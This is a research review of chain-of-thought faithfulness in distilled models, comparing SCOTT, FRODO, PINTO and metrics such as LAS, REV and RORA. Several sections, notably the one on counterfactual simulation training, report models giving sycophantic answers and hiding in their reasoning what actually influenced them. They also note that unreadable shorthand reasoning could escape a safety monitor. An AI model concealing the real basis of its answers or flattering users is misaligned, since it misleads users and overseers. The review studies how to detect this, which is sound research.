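*Making Reasoning Matter* compares three-billion-parameter models on StrategyQA and reports 82.1% for FRODO and 61.5% for SCOTT. But the two had different teachers. FRODO's was GPT-3, which scored 69.7% on that dataset, and SCOTT's was GPT-NeoX, which scored 55.3%. The gap could therefore come from the training objective, the quality of the teacher's rationales, or both.

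It may not use the results of the full SCOTT method. The accuracies it lists for SCOTT, 61.5% on StrategyQA and 65.0% on QASC, match those that Wang and colleagues reported for greedy rationales without the counterfactual loss. The full method scored slightly lower on both, so using its scores wouldn't change the ranking.

SCOTT's low scores in the experiments with LLaMA2 and Mistral are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that the counterfactual loss barely changed accuracy, but in these experiments SCOTT did far worse than ordinary training. Both papers describe the SCOTT baseline only as adding counterfactual data, so it isn't clear whether it used contrastive decoding. BIG-Bench Hard also includes some open-ended questions, which have no list of wrong answers to choose from. SCOTT may have scored low because its objective failed on these tasks or because it was adapted poorly.

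Scores vary between papers even for the same baseline. Dai and colleagues measured 54.2% for LLaMA2 with ordinary training on rationales, while Xie and colleagues measured 58.5% with the same kind of teacher and data split. This 4.3-point gap is larger than some of the gains from the new methods.

Higher accuracy wouldn't show that a model's answers depend on its rationales. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) point out in *Bypassing the Rationale* that a model can perform better with written reasoning even if its internal computation doesn't depend on the text. Of the four alternatives to SCOTT, only PINTO and FRODO come with tests that change the rationale and measure the effect on the answer. The effect is larger for FRODO, but its test uses arguments for a different answer, while PINTO's uses irrelevant text. Even a model that relies heavily on good arguments might answer from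 the question alone when the rationale is irrelevant.

### Correcting the rationale before following it

A student could depend on its rationale and still resist bad reasoning if it corrected its mistakes in writing before answering. After the claim about shoulder height, it would write that strawberries grow close to the ground, that picking them means bending, and that the answer is no. Its answer would then follow from the corrected text.

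CoPeD trains the student to rewrite wrong rationales, while SCOTT and FRODO train it to follow what the rationale supports. A method combining the two would also need the student to notice mistakes without help. In CoPeD's training, the label "the rationale is wrong" comes with the input, so the student never has to make that judgement. Whenever it goes on to answer, it first writes "the rationale is right". When Xie and colleagues had the student check its own rationales at test time, it struggled to tell whether they were correct.

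The student would also have to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate change. If a user edits the rationale to describe a farm that grows strawberries on waist-high tables, the user wants to know whether the answer changes to yes. A student that had learned to correct unusual claims might assume that picking the strawberries still requires bending and answer no.

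## Leakage-adjusted simulatability and related metrics

The papers on SCOTT, PINTO, FRODO and CasCoD all report a faithfulness score called LAS, but at least three of them give the formula for a simpler score. The two scores can differ widely because most rationales reveal their answers, and the simpler score doesn't adjust for this.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced LAS in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. At the time, researchers often judged a model's rationales by how many phrases they shared with human-written ones. But if the model answers B when the correct answer is A, a rationale for A will score well even though it can't explain why the model chose B.

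Hase and colleagues measured simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answer after reading its rationale. The observer can be a person, but they mostly used a second model, called a simulator, so that they could test thousands of answers.

### How LAS works

The simulator was a T5 model with 220 million parameters. It was trained to predict the answers of the model being explained, right or wrong, from questions and rationales. During training, the researchers randomly left out the question or the rationale so that the same simulator could predict an answer from both texts or from either one alone.

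At test time, it makes all three predictions for every question. Write $s_i(q,r)$, $s_i(q)$ and $s_i(r)$ for the results on question $i$, with 1 for a correct prediction of the model's answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the simulator is right from the rationale alone, so that $s_i(r)=1$, the rationale counts as leaking. LAS is the average gain from the rationale in each group, averaged equally over the two groups:

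$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,s_i(r)=k}\big[s_i(q,r)-s_i(q)\big], \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1\big).$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of leaking rationales and $n_0$ the number of non-leaking ones. These are invented results for 1,000 questions:

| Rationales | Number | Correct with the rationale | Correct without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 800 | 784 (98%) | 560 (70%) | 28 points |
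| Non-leaking | 200 | 110 (55%) | 130 (65%) | −10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 894 (89.4%) | 690 (69%) | 20.4 points |

The unadjusted simulatability gain is 20.4 points. LAS is 9, the average of the gains for leaking rationales (28) and non-leaking rationales (−10). LAS is lower because the non-leaking rationales reduced the simulator's accuracy, and LAS gives each of them four times the weight of a leaking one.

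If $p$ is the share of rationales that leak, the two scores differ by

$$\text{gain} - \text{LAS} = \big(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(\text{LAS}_1-\text{LAS}_0\big),$$

which is 0.3 × 38 = 11.4 points in this example. The simpler score is therefore higher whenever most rationales leak and the leaking ones help the simulator more.

The adjustment limits the influence of leaking rationales but doesn't remove the leaked answers. If the simulator can get the answer from the rationale alone, it will nearly always get it from the rationale and question together, so the gain in the leaking group is close to the simulator's error rate without the rationale. In the example, that error rate is 30% and the gain is 28 points. The gain would have been about the same if every leaking rationale had consisted only of "The answer is no" or "The answer is yes".

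The test for leakage is also crude when there are only two options. A simulator that gets no information from a rationale will still guess right about half the time, and each correct guess puts that rationale in the leaking group.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good argument often reveals its conclusion. By their simulator's estimate, human rationales leaked about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% of the time on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Half of the SNLI score for human rationales therefore came from the roughly 3% of cases without leakage.

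### What the original tests found

The researchers scored human rationales and four T5 model designs. The simulator had to predict the dataset's answers for the human rationales and each model's own answers for the models.

| Source of the rationale | LAS on CommonsenseQA | LAS on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.73 | 4.31 |
| Model that writes a rationale for every option, then chooses | 10.32 | 6.74 |
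| Model that writes one rationale, then answers | 3.76 | 0.55 |
| Separate-task model that sees its answer when it writes the rationale | −1.31 | 4.34 |
| Separate-task model that doesn't see its answer | −7.07 | −15.83 |

The best model, which works much like the later PINTO, scored about as well as people. Its higher score on SNLI is little evidence that it outperforms people, because the 95% confidence intervals are wide (plus or minus 3.84 points for people on CommonsenseQA and 4.53 for the best model on SNLI).

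A score below zero means that the rationales made the simulator's predictions worse on average, with the leaking and non-leaking groups weighted equally. The last model in the table wrote its answer and its rationale in separate runs, so the two could easily disagree. Hase and colleagues traced the low scores to non-leaking rationales, which tended to mislead the simulator.

The table also shows why the simulator's accuracy isn't enough on its own. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator was right 92.3% of the time with rationales from the separate-task model that saw its answer and 90.1% of the time with human rationales, but the LAS scores were −1.31 and 14.73, respectively.

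To check the simulator, three of the researchers did the same task by hand on 600 cases. Their judgements of which rationales leaked correlated at 0.53 with the simulator's. For the scores of individual cases, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, the correlation was 0.29. Half of the LAS score comes from the rationales that the simulator classes as non-leaking, but the researchers could tell the answer from 87 of the 214 in this group (41%).

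The simulator and the researchers also disagreed about which rationales were useful. The rationale corrected the simulator's prediction in 159 cases, but it did the same for the researchers in only 50 of these. In most of the others, it made no difference to the researchers, often because they could predict the answer from the question alone. LAS therefore measures how much a rationale helps a particular simulator, and a person may need less help or a different kind.

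Crowd workers rated rationales for 200 questions from each dataset on a five-point scale, and their ratings didn't track the LAS scores of individual cases. The best predictor of a rating was whether the rationale leaked. Leaking rationales averaged 2.58 on CommonsenseQA and 3.21 on SNLI, compared with 2.44 and 3.02 for non-leaking ones. People seem to like rationales that state their conclusion, so high ratings don't rule out leakage.

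### The score in SCOTT and FRODO

Like Wang and colleagues, the FRODO paper, *Making Reasoning Matter*, uses the name LAS for the plain simulatability gain, $\text{Acc}(q,r \rightarrow \hat{a}) - \text{Acc}(q \rightarrow \hat{a})$, where $\hat{a}$ is the student's answer. Without leakage groups, the score in the worked example would be 20.4 instead of 9.

The adjustment matters a lot for rationales like SCOTT's, most of which end by restating the answer. If a student wrote GPT-NeoX's rationale about the back not being a fruit and answered "no", a simulator could predict the answer from the last sentence. Without the adjustment, the rationale would get full credit even though its premises don't support the conclusion.

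A student loses credit when its rationale concludes "would not enjoy" but its answer is "yes", so the simulatability gain detects open contradictions, which are worth measuring.

Calculating true LAS for these students might not help much. If nearly every rationale restates the answer, the non-leaking group will be too small to give a reliable average. If every rationale leaks, the group is empty and LAS is undefined.

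The maximum value of both scores also depends on the questions. If the simulator can predict 70% of a student's answers from the question alone, the rationales can add at most 30 percentage points, and if it can predict 90%, they can add at most 10.

Suppose that rationales raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 90% for one student and from 85% to 97% for another. The rationales eliminate 75% of the simulator's errors for the first student and 80% for the second, but the gains are 30 and 12 points, so the second student looks much less faithful. The same effect may have lowered the scores of SCOTT's larger students. Hase and colleagues warn against comparing LAS across datasets for a similar reason.

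Changing the training can also move the ceiling. A counterfactual loss could raise the gain by making rationales more informative, or by making the student's answers harder to predict from the question alone. In the second case, the gain would rise even if the simulator were no more accurate with the rationale than before. Reporting both accuracies, not only their difference, would distinguish these cases.

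### REV: what does the rationale add to a restatement?

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) designed *REV* to give no credit for restating the answer. They first turn the question and answer into a single sentence, $b$. For example, the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator" become "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two T5 models to predict the answer, one from this sentence alone and one from the sentence and the rationale. The score of a rationale is

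$$\text{REV} = \log P_{g}(a \mid r, b) - \log P_{g'}(a \mid b),$$

where $g$ is the model that sees the rationale and $g'$ the one that doesn't.

Say the restatement alone gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.4. A rationale about mushrooms spoiling in warm air might raise it to 0.8, for a score of ln 2, or 0.69. Repeating the restatement would leave it at 0.4 and score 0. A rationale about drying mushrooms in the sun might lower it to 0.2 and score −0.69. (These probabilities are invented.)

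The main experiment used ECQA, a set of human-written rationales for CommonsenseQA. Bare restatements got low REV scores, as intended, but scored quite high on LAS and on the simulatability gain for the correct answer. Crowd workers also judged rationales from four sources on 230 questions by whether each justified its answer and how much information it added. They ranked people's rationales first, followed by those of a T5 model that saw the correct answer, one that answered before explaining, and one that explained before answering. REV gave the same order (0.79, 0.78, 0.58 and 0.56), while LAS reversed the last two. The difference between those two is small, so the low scores for restatements are better evidence for REV than the ranking.

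REV can also distinguish cases that accuracy-based scores cannot. LAS was zero for 56% of 250 rationales written by GPT-3. A zero may mean that the rationale was useless or that the evaluating model could already answer correctly without it. Because REV uses probabilities, it can detect when a rationale increases the model's confidence in a correct prediction.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues found another weakness in LAS. They added noise to a model's input until its rationales and answers degenerated, and LAS changed less than REV did. They suggest that the LAS simulator had overfitted to the degenerate pairs, because it trains on the model's own output. A simulator could also learn to use a meaningless pattern in a student's rationales if the pattern correlated with the student's answers. REV's two models train on correct answers and human rationales, which avoids this problem but makes the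 score depend on how good the human rationales are.

A high REV score doesn't mean the answer is right. When prompted to reason before answering CommonsenseQA questions, the large language models GPT-3 and LaMDA had average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99, but GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%. Their rationales mostly supported whatever answer they gave. REV also doesn't measure whether a rationale's claims are true.

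Its most serious weakness for SCOTT's datasets is that the restatement of a yes/no question can give away the answer. For example, "Someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries" already determines the answer "no". The model that sees only the restatement can predict the answer with near certainty, so even a perfect rationale adds almost nothing.

### RORA: removing the giveaway

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) pointed out this problem in *RORA*, and tried to remove the leaking part of the rationale instead. The score compares a model that has learned to ignore leaks, $\Phi$, with one that sees only the question, $\Theta$:

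$$\text{RORA} = \text{average of } \big[\log P_{\Phi}(a \mid q, r) - \log P_{\Theta}(a \mid q)\big].$$

Training $\Phi$ takes three steps. First, the researchers train a very simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone and find the words it relies on most. They keep this model small because a small model is more likely to use giveaway words than the argument itself.

Next, another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. One copy of the strawberry rationale might say "would not enjoy" and another "would happily enjoy", but both keep the correct answer "no" as the target. Finally, $\Phi$ trains on all the copies, with a penalty for using words that predict the answer in some copies but not in others.

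Simply deleting the giveaway words wouldn't work, because the gaps are themselves a clue. In "would ___ enjoy", the missing word is probably "not".

The researchers tested the metrics on StrategyQA. For a question about Chuck Norris riding a horse, the human-written facts are that Norris is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses. The researchers compared facts like these with the same facts plus "The answer is True", with a restatement of the question and answer, and with "The answer is True" alone. They also scored rationales generated by four language models. Here, the gain and LAS are in percentage points, and both measure how well an evaluating model predicts the correct answer.

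| Rationale | Simulatability gain | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 13.8 | 2.4 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts plus the answer | 40.6 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Restatement | 37.6 | 13.1 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer alone | 40.6 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4 | 31.6 | 16.1 | −0.066 | 0.283 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.1 | 21.5 | −0.083 | 0.253 |
| Llama2-7B | 12.1 | 8.4 | −0.035 | 0.100 |
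| Flan-T5 Large | 7.1 | 2.7 | −0.013 | 0.061 |

Only RORA scored the facts well above the two empty rationales, and adding the answer to the facts barely changed its score. The simulatability gain was 40.6 points both for the answer alone and for the facts with the answer. This is presumably the maximum, reached because the evaluating model was always right once it had seen the answer. LAS was undefined in both cases because every rationale leaked.

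On ECQA, where LAS could be calculated, "The answer is..." scored 50.6 points and the human-written rationales scored 36.5. The leakage adjustment therefore failed at its main task, since the least informative text got the highest score. Under RORA, "The answer is..." scored 0.025 and the human-written rationales scored 1.30.

Crowd workers rated the four language models' rationales on a scale from −1 to 3, with averages of 2.69 for GPT-4, 2.32 for GPT-3.5, 1.16 for Llama2 and 0.39 for Flan-T5. RORA and the ordinary simulatability gain both ranked the models in this order, while LAS ranked GPT-3.5 first and REV ranked Flan-T5 first. The case for RORA over simulatability gain therefore comes mainly from rationales that the researchers wrote to leak the answer. For individual rationales, RORA's correlation with the ratings was 0.36, which is modest but higher than REV's 0.05.

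RORA takes more work than the other metrics and depends on settings chosen by the researchers. In the RORA paper's tests, a weak penalty left some of the leak in the score, and a very strong one pushed every score towards zero. Rankings were stable across a wide range of penalties in between. RORA's first step chooses giveaway words by their average influence over the dataset, so it could miss a phrase that reveals the answer only in the context of one question.

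Like REV, RORA doesn't check whether a rationale's claims are true.

### Predicting answers to other questions

Leakage is less of a problem if the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed a test of this kind in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. An observer would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the rationale misled the observer about how the model answers such questions.

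This property is called counterfactual simulatability. "Counterfactual" here means that the question changes, and the rationale for the original question has to help predict the new answer. In SCOTT, the word means that the rationale argues for a different answer to the same question.

One original question was whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. It then answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. The rationale was plausible and supported the original answer, so it would have received full marks on an ordinary simulatability test.

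For each rationale, language models wrote up to ten related questions, and people decided what answer the rationale implied. They discarded a question if the rationale didn't imply an answer to it. With $C$ for the questions that remain, the score is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{q' \in C}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{expected answer to } q' = \text{model's answer to } q'\big].$$

A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions in $C$. It is higher for a broad rationale such as "humans don't eat meat", which applies to many different questions, than for a narrow one such as "Muslims don't eat pork".

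On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Guessing would give about 50%, since the questions have two possible answers. To check the method, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision was almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of a rationale's plausibility (0.01). Training a model to write rationales that people like may therefore not make its behaviour more predictable.

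Precision was about the same whether the model wrote its rationale before or after its answer. Averaged over the two GPT models, the difference was little more than one point on either of the study's datasets. A rationale written after the answer can't have affected it, so high precision is not evidence that the answer depended on the rationale.

The score doesn't subtract what the reader could have predicted without the rationale. A reader might have predicted GPT-4's answers well just by assuming they would all be correct. The score also doesn't distinguish a model that contradicts its rationale from one that lacks a fact needed to apply it. For example, a model might give the rationale that omnivores can use chopsticks without having learned that pigs are omnivores. If it then answers that pigs can't use chopsticks, its rationale counts as imprecise, although the model may have followed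 it consistently.

### Training models to be predictable

Hase had already tried simulatability as a training signal in the 2020 study. Training rewarded a model when the simulator could predict its answer from the question and rationale, and penalized it when the rationale alone was enough. On CommonsenseQA, this reduced leakage in one model from 85.6% to 75.2%. But only one of four changes in LAS with the more stable training method was statistically significant.

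In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had more success with predictions about other questions. Their method starts with pairs of prompts. In the simplest kind, one prompt contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the other is the same question without the cue. The model answers both. A simulator then reads the question with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer without the cue.

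The model's reasoning should attribute its answer to the professor if the professor changed that answer, but not if the model would have given the same answer anyway. The training discourages the model from hiding or inventing a cue's influence, but not from following cues.

When the reasoning misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. With $r^+, a^+$ for a successful example and $r^-, a^-$ for a misleading one, the loss is

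$$\mathcal{L} = -R\log P(r^+, a^+ \mid q) - \lambda R\log\big(1-P(r^-, a^- \mid q)+\epsilon\big).$$

The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or harmed the simulator, compared with a second simulator that saw the answer but not the reasoning. The 2023 precision score has no such baseline. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite.

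They scored the results with the G-mean, the square root of the product of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly labels as uninfluenced. A simulator that detects 40% of influenced answers and correctly labels 90% of the others scores 60%. A simulator that labels every answer as influenced scores zero.

Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets covering logic, ethics and law. On SNLI, the simulator went from detecting 12% of influenced answers to detecting 87%, while wrongly attributing answers to the cue less than 3% of the time. The simulator that saw only answers hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. Prompting the model to reason honestly was much less effective. Even with a prompt that described the test in detail,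 Qwen3-235B scored 25 points below its trained version.

In one example, a woman tells the model that she ate a doughnut her husband was saving and that she thinks it wasn't a big deal. Before training, the model agreed with her and did not mention that her opinion had influenced it. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so, but would adjust its answer to match her view. It still gave the sycophantic answer, but a reader could now tell that her opinion was the reason.

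The method also worked on cues the model hadn't seen in training and, in a test with a smaller model, on other datasets. Rewriting was important for this. On unseen cues, the full method reached a G-mean of 81%, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning without rewriting. Training without rewriting also took around five times as long to reach similar results on familiar cues.

Results were much weaker when the other question was a new one written by a language model, as in the eagle and penguin example. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning. On MMLU there was no improvement. It is easier to teach a model to mention a professor than to teach it to write a general rule that it will follow in other cases.

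Cues against an answer were also difficult. When a comment in the prompt marked an option as incorrect, training raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts trained separate models for cues and for new questions, and saw no transfer between the two. A model that has learned to report when a user's opinion changed its answer may still write misleading rationales for prompts without cues.

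## Editing the rationale to test whether the answer depends on it

Researchers calculate simulatability from a record of the student's questions, rationales and answers. The simulator is a separate model, and its predictions don't affect the student's run. Two students with identical records therefore get identical scores, even if one used its rationales and the other ignored them. REV and RORA have the same limitation because they also work from finished text.

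To measure how much the answer depends on the rationale, a researcher has to change the rationale, keep the question the same and see whether the student's answer changes. The student's own outputs rarely show how it would answer after an edited rationale $r'$, because it would seldom write $r'$ for that question. With teacher forcing, the researcher can replace the original rationale $r$ with $r'$ and measure $P(a \mid q, r')$.

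### Four invented students

Suppose four students all answer "no" to the strawberry question. Three of them write the same rationale, that strawberries grow close to the ground, picking them means bending, and bending hurts a bad back, so someone with back pain would not enjoy picking them.

The reasoning student works out its answer from those premises. The guessing student chooses "no" based on the words "back pain" and "enjoy" in the question, then writes a rationale to match. The copying student turns the last clause of its rationale into "no" and ignores the rest. The shorthand student works out its answer from a rationale such as "gnd; bnd+; bk−", which the simulator can't interpret.

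A researcher tries two edits. The first changes only the conclusion, to "would enjoy". The second deletes the conclusion and changes the premise so that the farm grows strawberries on waist-high tables and gives every picker a padded chair.

| Student | Simulatability gain | Answer after changing only the conclusion | Answer after changing the premise and deleting the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
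| Reasoning | High | Unclear | Yes |
| Guessing | High | No | No |
| Copying | High | Yes | Probably no |
| Shorthand | About zero | No conclusion to change | Yes, if the edit is in its shorthand |

Simulatability can't distinguish the first three students, and it gives the shorthand student the lowest score even though that student's answer depends on its rationale. The premise edit separates the students that use their premises from those that don't. Without a final clause to copy, the copying student would probably answer from the question instead.

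Changing only the conclusion exposes the copying student, but it is a poor test of the reasoning student because the edited rationale contradicts itself, so it isn't obvious what a good reasoner should answer.

Editing can't replace simulatability either. The shorthand student would pass the premise edit because its answer depends on its rationale. But a doctor or a safety monitor couldn't check its reasoning, because they couldn't read the shorthand.

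### SCOTT's two editing tests

Wang and colleagues edited their student models' rationales in two ways, on CommonsenseQA and CREAK. First, they replaced a random 50% of the tokens in each rationale a student wrote, fed the result back to the student by teacher forcing, and measured how much accuracy dropped. They took a larger drop as evidence that the student relied more on its rationale.

The student trained on human-written rationales dropped only 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA. Students trained on contrastive decoding rationales dropped more than those trained on greedy ones, and adding the counterfactual loss increased the drop.

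As in PINTO's test with irrelevant rationales, the fall in accuracy can understate how many answers changed. If the changed answers had switched at random to one of the other four options, a 1.1-point fall would mean that about 1.6% of answers changed. The true figure could be higher, but this student probably made little use of its rationales in this test.

The larger falls are harder to interpret. A rationale with half its words replaced might begin "Strawberries lamp close Tuesday the seven", which is unlike anything the student saw in training. The student might do badly because the text is strange, whether or not it normally reasons from its rationales. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) raises the same concern about unfamiliar inputs and tests models by changing their internal activations instead.

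Random replacement can also fail to detect that the answer depends on the rationale. If the correct option appears in the rationale as a single token, it remains about half the time, and if it appears twice, at least one copy remains about 75% of the time. A student that copies the option from the rationale could then give the same answer even when the rest of the rationale is nonsense.

In the second test, Wang and colleagues replaced the student's rationale with one the teacher had written for the correct answer, or with a human-written one if the student was trained on human rationales. They measured how much accuracy rose, to simulate a user correcting the student's reasoning. Human rationales helped less than the teacher's. Contrastive decoding led to larger gains, and the counterfactual loss increased them further.

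The teacher's rationales often state the answer, so a student that only copied it would improve greatly. The test shows that a user can change the student's answer by supplying a different rationale, but that rationale might have to state the answer.

Each student also received replacement rationales of the same kind it was trained on, such as greedy replacements for the student trained on greedy rationales. The human rationales may therefore have helped less because they stated the answer less plainly, not because the student trained on them ignored them. Giving every student the same rationales would have settled this.

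The effect of the counterfactual loss is easier to trust, because students trained with and without it received replacements from the same decoding method. Both tests also used the [Factual] tag, under which a student could in principle have kept answering from the question. So there is decent evidence that the loss made ordinary answers depend more on something in the rationale, though that could be the argument or just its last clause.

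### Changing one premise

A better edit would change one premise and delete every statement of the conclusion, so that the rationale implies one new answer. The researcher could then count how often the student gives that answer, which is more informative than a fall in accuracy.

This is difficult with commonsense questions. Even with waist-high tables and padded chairs, someone with back pain might not enjoy an afternoon of picking strawberries. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer.

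One task is grading chemistry answers. The model fills in a rubric of six to eight true/false entries, each with a weight, and then gives a score. In a shorter, invented example, the rubric has three entries worth 2, 3 and 4 points. If the model marks the first two true and the third false, the score should be 5. If a researcher then changes the second entry to false, the score should be 2, a number that doesn't appear in the edited rubric as the total.

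The other tasks were checking claims against a list of sub-questions, checking statements against a table, and predicting the output of a short program after writing out its steps. Write $m$ for the model's intermediate text, $m^*$ for the edited version, $y$ and $y^*$ for the answers the model gives with each, and $C$ for the fixed rule. The strict score counts only cases where the model follows the rule both before and after the edit:

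$$F_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ C(m_i^*)=y_i^*\big].$$

Somov and colleagues compared this strict score with the share of cases where the model followed the rule before the edit, which measures only consistency. They tested twelve models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. On three of the four tasks, the strict score averaged around 20 points lower. On the table task the gap was about 7 points, but the models were often inconsistent there even before the edit.

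The gap was largest in the programming task, where Qwen3-235B gave an output that matched its written steps 74% of the time. After the researchers changed a value in those steps, it gave the output implied by the edit only 17% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output without using the edited steps.

A model might also fail to follow an edit because it can't do the final calculation. To test this, the researchers had the model pass its rubric, list or program steps to a tool that applied the rule. The gap then fell below 3 points in most cases. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the calculation.

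That conclusion seems too strong. With the tool, the answer can only come from the text the model passes to it, so a model that used to answer straight from the question can no longer do so. The gap should therefore close under either explanation. The researchers favour the second explanation for the programming task, where the larger Qwen models improved most.

They also trained models on edited examples using direct preference optimisation, with the answer that followed the edit as the preferred response and the original answer as the rejected one. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the strict score on the grading task from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, the strict score fell from 31% to 29%, even though accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and consistency before the edit rose from 72% to 93%. Measuring only accuracy and consistency would have made the training look very successful on this task.

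These models filled in forms, so the results may not carry over to a student that writes paragraphs. But a form with a fixed scoring rule should be one of the easiest kinds of rationale to follow.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Making Reasoning Matter*, the 2024 paper that introduced FRODO, used causal mediation analysis to measure separately how much the question affects the answer through the rationale and how much it affects the answer directly.

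The researchers start with a question $X_0$ and its rationale $R_0$, then create a similar question $X_1$ with its own rationale $R_1$. Write $Y_{ij}$ for the model's answer when it sees question $X_i$ with rationale $R_j$. The two effects are

$$\text{direct} = \text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{10}), \qquad \text{indirect} = \text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{01}).$$

The direct effect comes from changing only the question, and the indirect effect from changing only the rationale. A guessing student would have a large direct effect and an indirect effect of zero.

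In one example, $X_0$ is "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" and $X_1$ replaces Vulcan with Neptune. The rationale for $X_0$ is that Poseidon is the Greek god of the sea, while Vulcan is the Roman god of fire. The rationale for $X_1$ is that Poseidon and Neptune are both gods of the sea. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers ask about Vulcan but supply the rationale about Neptune.

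GPT-4 wrote the altered questions, and the researchers removed bad ones by hand. They tested twelve models on StrategyQA, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and a set of questions about causes. In the first experiment, ChatGPT and GPT-4 used their own rationales. In the second, ChatGPT and the smaller models used rationales from GPT-4. This table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

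| Model | Source of rationales | StrategyQA, indirect | StrategyQA, direct | GSM8K, indirect | GSM8K, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Itself | 40.0 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT | Itself | 15.3 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | GPT-4 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
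| Flan-T5-11B | GPT-4 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 12.2 |

Each model's dependence on its rationales varied by task. ChatGPT had a far larger indirect effect in maths than on StrategyQA, while the reverse was true of GPT-4. ChatGPT's indirect effect on StrategyQA also fell from 15.3 to 2.6 points when the rationales came from GPT-4. This sensitivity to the source is another reason to be careful with SCOTT's second test, which gave different students rationales from different sources.

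The paper suggests that training on human feedback may discourage models from using their reasoning. The evidence for this is mixed, because LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and ChatGPT both had such training, but the indirect effect in maths was only 1.4 points for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 57.8 for ChatGPT.

A model's accuracy limits these numbers, because a model that solves 70% of the problems can't lose more than 70 points, and one that is barely better than chance can lose very little. This may be why most of the effects on the questions about causes were small in the second experiment. It may also partly explain why LLaMA-3-70B's indirect effect in maths fell from 66.9 points on problems with two reasoning steps to 37.5 on problems with six. Longer problems are probably harder, so the model would have had fewer correct answers to lose.

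The paper also reports that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given an altered rationale. This figure matches the average of GPT-4's three indirect effects (40.0, 21.0 and 29.1), but those measure falls in accuracy, so the share of answers that changed could be higher.

All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The definitions are still useful because they distinguish a model that responds to its rationale from one that responds only to the question.

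### When an answer should survive an edit

GPT-4 had a low indirect effect in maths because it often treated the altered steps as mistakes and went on to solve the problem correctly. This counted against it on the measure, although most people would want a model to correct such mistakes.

The Vulcan example has the same problem. The question is about Vulcan but the rationale is about Neptune, so a careful reader would disregard the rationale. Qwen3-235B may likewise have been right to follow the program in its prompt over a written step that contradicted it, so an answer that stays the same after an edit can be a sign of sound reasoning.

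Testing a student with both worse and better rationales can help show whether it corrects mistakes in them or ignores them. A student that corrects mistakes should resist a bad rationale but benefit from a good one, while a student that ignores its rationales should respond to neither. In SCOTT's tests, the student trained on human rationales hardly suffered from damaged rationales and gained relatively little from good ones, which looks more like ignoring them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because people wrote this student's good rationales, which may have stated the answer less often.

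Somov and colleagues also introduced an error when a model's rubric or list was right and corrected it when it was wrong. If models ignored edits mainly because they rightly corrected errors in them, they should have followed the corrections more often than the errors. Most models followed the errors more often. This could partly be a selection effect, because the corrections came from cases that the model had already got wrong, which were probably harder.

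They also told the models that someone might have altered the intermediate text and that it should take priority over everything else, including common sense. If the models had ignored the edits only because the edits looked like mistakes, the instruction should have helped a lot. Qwen3-8B's strict score rose from 52% to 63% on grading, fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking, and stayed the same on the other two tasks. Llama-3.1-8B improved on two tasks and got worse on two.

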